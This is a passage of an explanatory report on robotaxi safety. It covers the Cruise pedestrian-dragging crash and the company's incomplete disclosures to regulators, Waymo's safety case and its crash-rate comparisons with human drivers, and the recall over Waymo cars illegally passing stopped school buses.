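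The dragging after the collision was avoidable. Exponent's analysis, part of an inquiry report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, traces the car's second movement to two errors.

The software's first error was misjudging where the car had hit her. After an impact, the software estimated the point of contact from the last known positions of nearby objects. The car's own body hid most of the woman from its lidar in those final moments, leaving only a raised leg in view. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it and recorded a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision only required the car to pull over in the outermost lane.

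The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should not have moved it. But Cruise's digital map had the edge of the lane wrong, and the software calculated that the car still needed to move over. Less than a tenth of a second after stopping, the car set off again with the woman underneath and reached 7.7 mph.

The Cruise car stopped after 20 feet because the pedestrian's body interfered with a wheel and the system detected that the car was not moving properly. Without that signal, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not classify or track them.

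### When pulling over is the wrong fallback

Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a live lane. San Francisco officials had also repeatedly complained about stranded Cruise cars blocking traffic and emergency crews. Koopman suggests this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that moved out of the way quickly.

Moving the car to a stable stop, or minimal risk condition, is safe only if nobody is under the car or touching it. Cruise's software did not check this before moving the car, and in the 2023 crash this manoeuvre was the most dangerous part.

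A rough calculation shows why waiting would have been better. Suppose that staying in the lane for 30 seconds carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of another serious injury. Moving immediately is then safer only if it is less likely than that to seriously injure someone. No software could justify that much confidence just after hitting something that might be a pedestrian. Cruise's system treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian when it chose its response to a collision, so it did not need to classify the woman correctly to be cautious.

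If the car had waited, a remote assistant could have looked at the camera images. Cruise's remote staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within about five seconds, but by then it was already moving. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have prevented the dragging. The woman survived with severe injuries.

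### What Cruise told people and what it left out

Cruise's remote contractors had seen and heard much of the crash, but the company's incident team initially recorded it as minor. A bystander called the emergency services, and neither Cruise nor its contractors appear to have done so. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise manager messaged colleagues that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees, including senior leaders, knew this before that day's meetings with officials.

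The inquiry report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel describes what each audience received. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety nationwide, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued Cruise's driverless permits.

| Audience | What Cruise provided | Did Cruise point out the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, meeting on 3 October | The full video, with interruptions that hid the end | No |
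| California DMV, meeting on 3 October | Probably the full video, with connection problems; the DMV says that it ended at the first stop | No |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video | Yes |
| Journalists | A shortened video and a statement that the car stopped immediately | No |
| NHTSA, written reports after 1 and 10 days | A description of the crash | No |
| NHTSA, written report after 30 days | A revised description | Yes |

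Cruise also sent NHTSA the full video a few hours after their meeting, which is evidence against a plan to hide everything. But the company knew how much the dragging mattered. Notes from a preparatory meeting show that its deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue". Staff planned to show the video without commentary and answer questions afterwards. When the connection failed, nobody described the dragging to NHTSA.

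Cruise's leaders were more concerned with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the first impact. Their complaint was fair, since early reports left out the Nissan. But staff kept telling journalists that the Cruise car had stopped immediately, hours after senior leaders had learned that it hadn't. On 5 October, Cruise declined to respond when a *Forbes* reporter asked about the dragging.

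Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had deliberately misled them. That conclusion deserves some caution because the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

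The software engineer Dan Luu considers Cruise's behaviour normal for a technology company, and probably more open than that of most large ones. If he is right, the problem goes beyond a few bad managers at Cruise. An ordinary software company can often wait for customers to ask about a fault, but this does not work with regulators, who cannot ask about an event they do not know happened.

Blame within Cruise also briefly resembled a moral crumple zone. A paralegal had drafted the first written report to NHTSA, and the inquiry stressed how little the paralegal was supervised. But Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director had both approved a draft that omitted the dragging.

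### Penalties and the end of the robotaxis

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. It recalled 950 cars the following month. Its chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and the company laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). GM had let Cruise run largely independently, but Fortune (2024) reports that GM then replaced nearly all of Cruise's management.

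The financial penalties came later and were small. California's Public Utilities Commission approved a $112,500 payment from Cruise in June 2024. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports and to accept closer supervision. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement that would let it avoid prosecution if it complied for three years. That admission is hard to reconcile with the milder account in the inquiry Cruise had commissioned.

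GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The crash was not the only reason, but the suspension had taken Cruise's driverless cars off the road while competitors kept operating. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the fines of about $2 million.

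These penalties mostly punished poor disclosure and did little to settle who should be held responsible for the decision to let a car move by itself after hitting somebody. If Cruise had fully described the dragging on the first morning, it might have kept its permits longer, even though its cars would have had the same fault. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has since created specific offences for companies that withhold safety information.

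### Warning signs before each crash

Uber had plenty of evidence that its cars would meet people crossing the road away from crossings. Its safety drivers told the NTSB that this happened routinely, and the company trained drivers for it using motorised dummies on a closed course. Testing the automated system against a dummy with a bicycle could have exposed the changing classifications and the lost tracking history.

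After the crash, Uber simulated the same scene with revised software that kept an object's history and accounted for people crossing anywhere. The new version identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the point of impact and braked in time. Uber could also have found the danger in its own design documents, since the one-second pause relied on an alert driver and Uber's cabin recordings showed that drivers were not always alert.

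The fault at Cruise was harder to find by watching the cars drive. Earlier incidents had involved blocked roads and a collision with a fire engine, and the company learned little from them about what a car would do with a person underneath it. Cruise could have reviewed the pull-over rule and asked what would happen if the software got the point of impact wrong. A test with a dummy under the car would then have shown whether the system could detect a trapped person. Checking the map might have prevented this dragging, but the next wrong inference could have caused another one elsewhere.

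Both companies' driving records looked reassuring. Uber's cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and in 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents it had recorded, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. By Cruise's count, its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. That record gave some information about how often Cruise's cars hit people, but none about what they would do after hitting someone, because by that count it had never happened.

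## Waymo's safety evidence

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, more than 50 times the distance Cruise had recorded before its crash in San Francisco. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Before it releases new software, the company uses tests and simulations to argue that its cars will be safe enough. After the release, it compares their crashes with those of human drivers. It needs the earlier argument because crashes can be counted only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

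### The argument before launch

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case, the structured argument that its service is acceptably safe. The top claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning the risk left after all precautions is low enough for society to accept. The claim covers the whole taxi service, including dispatch, roadside crews and remote assistance.

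Waymo divides its safety claim among three classes of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a sensor layout that leaves a blind spot. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to other road users. In-service operational hazards are the remaining dangers of running a taxi fleet, such as an intruder getting into a car.

For each hazard, engineers trace the chain of events from trigger to harm. Suppose dirt on a sensor stops the car from detecting cyclists, and the car drifts towards the edge of its lane. Somebody gets hurt only if a cyclist is there and neither the car nor the cyclist avoids the collision. Engineers can break the chain at several points, for example by fitting a sensor cleaner or making the car slow down when its view is poor. They can also measure each step, whereas a crash count covers only the last one.

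To look for gaps in its tests of driving behaviour, Waymo sorts them by five attributes:

- how severe the possible harm is;
- whether the Waymo car or another road user started the conflict;
- whether the test concerns obeying the law, staying out of conflicts or avoiding a collision once a conflict has begun;
- whether the driving system is working normally or has a fault;
- whether the measure applies to single events or only to totals.

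Legal compliance in this scheme extends to what a car does after a collision, which is where Cruise's software failed.

### Tests and acceptance criteria

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes tests in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Simulation can replay a near miss thousands of times with small changes. Closed courses let engineers test real sensors and brakes in situations too dangerous to stage in traffic. Driving on public roads exposes the vehicles to events that the engineers did not anticipate.

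*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with a model of a sober human driver who is looking at the danger. This is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, because real drivers are often tired or distracted. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles the mistakes people make, but reconstructing human crashes does not test for failures peculiar to software, such as driving off with a pedestrian under the car.

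Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve acceptance criteria that Waymo considers before a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Known hazards, their causes and the measures against them |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each requirement |
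| Collision avoidance | Performance against a reference driver when others cause a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other traffic |
| Rules of the road | How often the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
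| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Unresolved risks and the deadlines for dealing with them |
| Field safety | Problems in daily service, with the option of suspending it |

The predicted collision rate combines real collisions with simulated versions of near misses, which gives Waymo more events to study than crashes alone would. Some other criteria measure the staff's diligence more than how well the vehicles drive. For example, the system safety criterion includes the percentage of planned analyses that staff have finished, but a company could finish them all and still have overlooked a hazard.

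### The release decision

Each evaluation method is the responsibility of a specialist, who proposes its targets and reports on how the new software performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the final decision. The Board also approves the targets before each evaluation cycle, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

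The Board can limit a release instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. It can exclude dense fog, cap the fleet's mileage, allow fewer miles in a city with unfamiliar weather, or install the software in a few cars first. If an unnoticed fault adds the same risk to every mile, driving a tenth of the usual distance in the first week cuts the fault's expected harm that week by 90%. The limit also gives staff time to find the fault.

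The Board weighs the twelve results by judgement because, according to Favarò and colleagues, nobody can yet combine risks from such different sources into a single number. No criterion takes formal priority, although a single event has in the past been enough to block a release. Judgement is a sensible way to compare a crash forecast with a cybersecurity review, which have no common unit, but it means that even someone with all twelve reports could not calculate whether the Board had made the right decision.

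### What UL 4600 requires

UL 4600 is an American standard for assessing the safety cases of self-driving cars and other autonomous machines. If a company claims that its car reliably detects pedestrians at night and offers test results as evidence, it must also explain why tests on particular streets, with particular pedestrians, justify the claim about other streets.

UL's *Intent and key principles* lists the topics a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity, how people interact with the vehicle, and safety over its whole life. The company must keep a log of hazards but can choose any reasonable method of finding them. UL's published standard has included requirements on what a vehicle does after an incident since March 2023, seven months before Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian.

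ANSI/UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk, so two companies could both meet it while accepting very different chances of killing someone. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's principal contributors, explains that a company needs an independent assessor, who can be one of its own employees. The company does not have to make its safety case public.

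### What outsiders cannot see

Waymo has published the method behind its safety case but not the safety case. Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 work "a methods paper, not a results paper", and the 2025 paper on acceptance criteria leaves out the numerical targets. Outsiders can learn, for example, that Waymo predicts collisions per million miles, but not what rate would stop a release or how the current software scored. The Safety Board's reasons are not public either. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to show that a car is ready.

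Safety cases are vulnerable to confirmation bias because the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. To counter this, Waymo assigns the writing to safety experts who did not develop or carry out the evaluations, and another internal reviewer checks the result. These precautions help, but everyone involved works for Waymo, which wants to deploy more cars.

Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, an outside testing and certification company, audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching remote assistance. They concluded that the safety case programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and an international standard, ISO 15026-2. The audit is evidence that Waymo follows its own procedures and that they match accepted practice. It did not establish the safety case's top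 claim, that the remaining risk is low enough.

### The federal crash-reporting order

In 2021 NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, issued its Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects and enforce recalls, so the order is poorly suited to comparing robotaxis with human drivers.

Companies do not have to report how many miles they drive. Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of its own study. The federal crash-reporting order used to cover trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. A 2025 amendment brought the damage threshold closer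 to the one for human drivers, who generally have to tell the police only about injuries or damage above roughly $1,000. People still leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported.

The institute's researchers removed duplicates from the 2021 to 2024 reports, along with incidents in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash had occurred. That left 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22 per cent of these to the police. A raw count would therefore make robotaxis look far worse than human drivers.

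The order also does not cover near misses or sensor failures, and Tesla's descriptions of its crashes are redacted in the public database. Regulators also depend on companies to describe events fully, which Cruise failed to do.

### Crash rates against human drivers

Waymo compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with that of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas. The comparison covers surface streets and excludes freeways, where Waymo's cars have driven relatively little. The results run to June 2026 and are given per million miles. The intervals in the last column are calculated from Waymo's published figures, treating the human rate as exact.

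| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | −85% to −99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | −77% to −85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −79% to −85% |

The first interval is the widest because Waymo's figures imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The injury comparison involves about 183 Waymo crashes, so chance affects it less. Human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities, so the random error in their crash rate is tiny by comparison. The intervals account only for chance, not for mistakes in the benchmark.

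Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates drivers never report. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent. The correction is uncertain because it relies on national estimates and reporting habits may vary between cities, but it cannot account for most of the gap.

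Location has a larger effect. Suppose human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice per million miles in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 2.8 crashes per million miles. If a taxi fleet does 70 per cent of its driving downtown, it should be compared with a human rate of 4.8, which is what people would average if they split their driving the same way. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing each city into small areas and weighting the human crash rate in each area by Waymo's mileage there.

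| City or region | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Waymo's injury rate varies much less between cities than the human benchmark does, so the percentage reduction for each city depends heavily on the benchmark. A 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco does not mean that the cars drive better there than in Phoenix.

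Earlier studies by Waymo's researchers found a similar pattern. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises one that covered 7.1 million miles and found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but only 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven crash types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

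IIHS provides the most useful outside check. It counted 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. Injury crashes were 81 per cent lower, close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, however, police-reportable crashes were only 35 per cent lower. This figure and Waymo's 90 per cent reduction for injuries cover different crashes and periods, so they don't conflict, but a percentage is hard to interpret unless the kind of crash is specified.

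### Being in a crash and causing one

Waymo's crash counts include collisions regardless of fault, and so does the human benchmark. For example, if a driver runs into a Waymo that is waiting at a red light, the collision counts as a Waymo crash. Even a fleet that never caused a crash would therefore have a crash rate above zero.

Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a Waymo brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other. The federal order may require a report of such a crash. Leaving these crashes out is reasonable because police records do not list untouched vehicles, so counting them only for Waymo would distort the result. They still matter, however, if robotaxis disrupt traffic in ways that human drivers do not.

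Insurance claims are a closer measure of responsibility than crash counts, because an injured person claims against the party they blame. A study of 25 million driverless miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's participation, found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. This makes it unlikely that Waymo was responsible for a large number of crashes despite its low overall crash rate, although a claim is not a court's finding of fault.

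The right kind of benchmark for Waymo's crash rate is the number of crashed vehicles per mile, because Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate with the first figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

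The mix of crashes can also mislead, because a crash type's share of the total does not show how often it happens. Waymo has 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes per mile than the human benchmark, although they make up about 48 per cent of its injury crashes and 17 per cent of the benchmark's. Their share is high because other types of crash have fallen even more.

### How many miles for a verdict on deaths

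Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles provide little evidence. Suppose a fleet has a constant death rate of λ per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is

P(0) = e^(−λn)

If a fleet's true death rate is λ per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent, which is ln(20)/n, or about 3/n. A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could therefore still have a true rate as high as about three deaths per 100 million miles.

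At a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. The research organisation RAND published the 275 million figure in 2016, when it seemed very distant. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* gives a US rate of 1.1 for 2025, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles. In June 2026, Waymo's total mileage was short of that by less than about a million miles.

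Bauranov reports two deaths in Waymo's 200 million miles by February 2026, or 1.0 per 100 million miles. Each death increases the miles Waymo must drive to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million.

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 705 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 956 million |

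Two deaths in 200 million miles give an upper bound of about 3.1 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly three times the national rate, and a lower bound of about a sixth of the national rate. Bauranov describes the record as "somewhat better" than that of human drivers, which is arithmetically correct, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The national rate is also a crude benchmark. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle in the crash, while a Waymo total counts the whole death even if another driver caused it. Waymo includes deaths among serious injuries rather than reporting them separately, because it considers the mileage too small for a significant result. That is statistically reasonable, and the reduction in serious injuries is good indirect evidence that deaths will be lower too, but it is not proof, because the crashes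 that kill people may differ from those that injure them.

### Objections to the averages

Waymo's total covers many versions of its software, including retired ones, so a new version could be less safe without noticeably changing the average. If an update doubled the injury crash rate for 5 million miles, it would cause about seven injury crashes instead of three, but the fleet's lifetime rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.69 per million miles.

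Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown, and that dividing the data by version would leave too few crashes for a reliable comparison. Studies of automatic braking also pool different manufacturers' products. These are good reasons to use the total to judge the programme as a whole, but it doesn't show whether a particular update is safe. Waymo assesses that in its release process, whose results are not public.

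People also disagree about which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, and some people would rather know whether a robotaxi is safer than a sober professional in a new vehicle. Waymo answers that the whole driving population is the right benchmark for measuring the effect on road safety today, and that no public data give the mileage of sober drivers or taxis. The insurance study compared Waymo with recent car models and found that its rate of bodily injury claims was 90 per cent lower, against 92 per cent lower when compared with all vehicles. The harder comparison, with attentive drivers, has been made only in simulation.

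Robotaxis also drive empty some of the time, which makes their injury figures look somewhat better because there are no occupants to injure. However, airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by about the same proportion as the injury figures.

Lower crash rates per mile do not guarantee fewer crashes in total, because cheap robotaxis might increase traffic. The total depends on how much human driving the robotaxis replace, so Waymo uses the wrong threshold when it argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent to cancel the benefit. At an 82 per cent lower crash rate, robotaxis that drive five miles for each human-driven mile they replace would still slightly reduce injury crashes, but a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey would add to them.

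Waymo's employees wrote much of the research, and the company has an interest in the result. It has published its methods in peer-reviewed journals, offers the data for download, and identifies each crash so that others can match it with the federal record. Waymo (2025) also logs changes to its methods in release notes. The insurers' institute's findings on injury crashes agree with Waymo's, which is stronger reassurance than peer review because reviewers rarely rebuild a dataset. However, the institute relied on Waymo's own mileage figures and on reports the companies submitted.

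### How a low average can hide a repeated failure

An average crash rate is a sum over every kind of situation that a car meets:

crashes per mile = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃ + …

Here e is how many times per mile the car meets a situation, and p is the chance that the encounter ends in a crash. A rare situation adds little to the sum even if the car handles it badly.

Waymo could truthfully report 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers even if its cars kept repeating the same dangerous mistake. Suppose a situation arises once every 100,000 miles, the software makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of five, and one mistake in 500 injures somebody. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would make more than 540 dangerous mistakes but cause only about one injury, which would raise Waymo's total of injury crashes by about half a per cent.

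Failures that hurt no one do not appear in the average. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, lists 12 citations and no collisions. Bauranov describes another pattern, in which robotaxis keep moving after they hit something. Eight months after the Cruise crash, a Waymo caught on a metal barrier and pushed it along, scraping five parked cars. Bauranov argues that the goal should be "zero repeats" and that regulators should be able to make every company test for a failure once one company discovers it.

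Every car in a fleet with the same software can make the same mistake in the same situation until engineers correct it. Human drivers also repeat mistakes, but theirs vary from person to person. Shared software has the advantage that one update can correct a mistake in every car.

Counting mistakes per encounter would reveal such failures much sooner than counting crashes per mile. Waymo's acceptance criterion for traffic rules allows for success rates per encounter, but its public safety data do not include them. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the situation arises once every 100,000 miles, collecting that many encounters would take about 300 million miles of ordinary driving, more than Waymo had completed by June 2026. Engineers therefore have to create most of the encounters in simulation or on a closed course,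 which they can do only for situations they have thought of.

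## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children, even though the company's overall crash rate is far below that of human drivers. When an American school bus picks up or drops off students, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side. Drivers must wait because a child may be about to cross the road. The incidents caused no known injuries, but they led to a recall of 3,067 vehicles and to investigations by two federal agencies: NHTSA, which can order recalls, and the NTSB, which can only recommend changes.

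### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

According to the NTSB's preliminary account, which relies on video, the Waymo approached the bus from the opposite direction with nobody inside the car. It was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. International Business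 Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) instead places the Waymo behind the bus.

Five human drivers therefore passed the same bus illegally, four of them before the assistant answered. The assistant may have inferred from the moving traffic that the signals were off, although the Board has not said so. The last driver may have taken the Waymo's departure to mean it was safe to go. The Board has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also looking at similar incidents in Austin, including one two days later that involved a bus on a route for students with special needs.

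### Why the second opinion did not help

The car did well on two of the three parts of contextual awareness. It perceived the bus, since it stopped and sent a query about the signals, and it detected its own uncertainty. Interpretation failed because the software did not determine what the lights and stop arms meant, and the assistant then got it wrong.

Asking for help was the right decision because the car had already stopped and waiting did little harm, whereas a wrong guess could have killed a child. The weakness was that a single mistaken "No" was enough to send the car past the bus.

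An assistant's second opinion can make the car safer or less safe, depending on how the car combines it with the software's. Suppose that in 2 per cent of encounters the software would wrongly conclude that a bus's signals are off, and that an assistant would do so in 1 per cent. If the car moves when either decides that the signals are off, it passes the bus illegally in about 3 per cent of encounters, more than with the software alone. If it moves only when both agree, and their mistakes are unrelated, the figure falls to 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

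The software and the remote assistant are unlikely to make completely unrelated mistakes, because the assistant looks through the car's own cameras. Glare that confuses the software can also confuse the person. On East Oltorf Street, the three cars in the lane beside the bus drove between the bus and the Waymo, so they could have briefly hidden the stop arms from both the software and the assistant. Austin's school buses carry cameras that could supply a different view, and Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that online tracking apps show where school buses are.

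The assistant also needs enough time to look, because a strobe light is dark between flashes and a still image or quick glance can miss it. The Board has not published what the assistant's screen showed or how long the assistant looked. Assistants have the least time when many requests for help arrive at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

Training should cover what an active school bus looks like from the front and what the law requires in the state where the car is driving. Clearer questions would help too. A "No" to "Is this a school bus with active signals?" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that its lights are off. "Is the stop arm out?" is harder to misunderstand.

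Finally, the car needs a rule for when its software still detects a stop arm after the assistant has said "No". The safest rule is to keep waiting until a second person has looked or the bus has driven away. However, some cars will then wait needlessly beside a parked bus with a faulty arm and hold up traffic.

Almost six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA told Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 3 December 2025). The agency also demanded video of any remote assistance involved in an incident, and documents on how Waymo designs and changes the assistants' interface.

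### How a courtesy rule caused illegal passes

The incident in January came after Waymo had already announced a repair.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the Waymo software release that introduced the fault |
| 22 September | A Waymo drives around a school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its first inquiry |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all affected cars |
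| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| Mid-January 2026 | The district's count reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the recall worked |

In Atlanta, a Waymo robotaxi came out of a side street and stopped beside a school bus. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) shows that the agency opened its inquiry based on a single media report of the incident. The agency considered earlier incidents likely, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

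The Atlanta incident also prompted the Austin school district to search its own bus footage, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district found a series of violations that none of its drivers had reported.

Waymo's recall report to NHTSA attributes the problem to a conflict between the requirement to wait for school buses and the requirement to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking it, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

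The feature for keeping out of the way had existed before without causing this behaviour. The fault appeared only when that feature and the new predictions worked together near a stopped school bus, so testing either one alone could have missed it.

Waymo's explanation may be incomplete. The company deployed the August release widely in mid-September and dates the first known case to 22 September, but Fox 7 Austin reports that the Austin violations began in the first week of classes in August. If so, some of the earliest violations may have had another cause.

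Koopman thinks it is important to know how long Waymo's cars had been passing stopped school buses. If they had been doing so for months, the company either failed to detect the problem in its monitoring or failed to act on it. If the behaviour was new, the safety record of earlier versions had not predicted it.

### A recall without a garage

Waymo owns every car in this recall, so it didn't need to send letters or arrange dealer appointments. Repairs in a mechanical recall often depend on owners taking their cars to a dealer after the manufacturer writes to them. In late October, Waymo decided to send out the fix without waiting for the next regular release, and every affected car had it by 17 November.

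Waymo issued the recall more than three weeks later, after its Safety Board had compared the problem with how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. The filing put the defect and the remedy on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific claim to check, but it took no cars off the road.

A software repair is easy to deliver but harder to verify. A mechanic can inspect a new brake hose and compare it with the old one, but a software change may work at one bus stop and fail at another. Verification is also harder because the November update included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. The August release introduced the fault, and a later release could bring it back.

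The remedy also addressed only the cause that Waymo had identified. The new software no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over waiting for a school bus. That change would not correct a wrong answer from a remote assistant, so the January incident could have happened even if the update worked as Waymo described.

### The school district's requests

Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the school district's lawyers, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee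 that its cars would obey the law.

Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of the cars involved in those five violations may have been running the old software. That makes the violations weaker evidence against the fix. But Waymo had told the district that the updates were in place, and a school has no way of knowing which version a car passing its bus is running.

Four days after the letter, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours, had a fix and would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A police official for the district said Waymo disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk.

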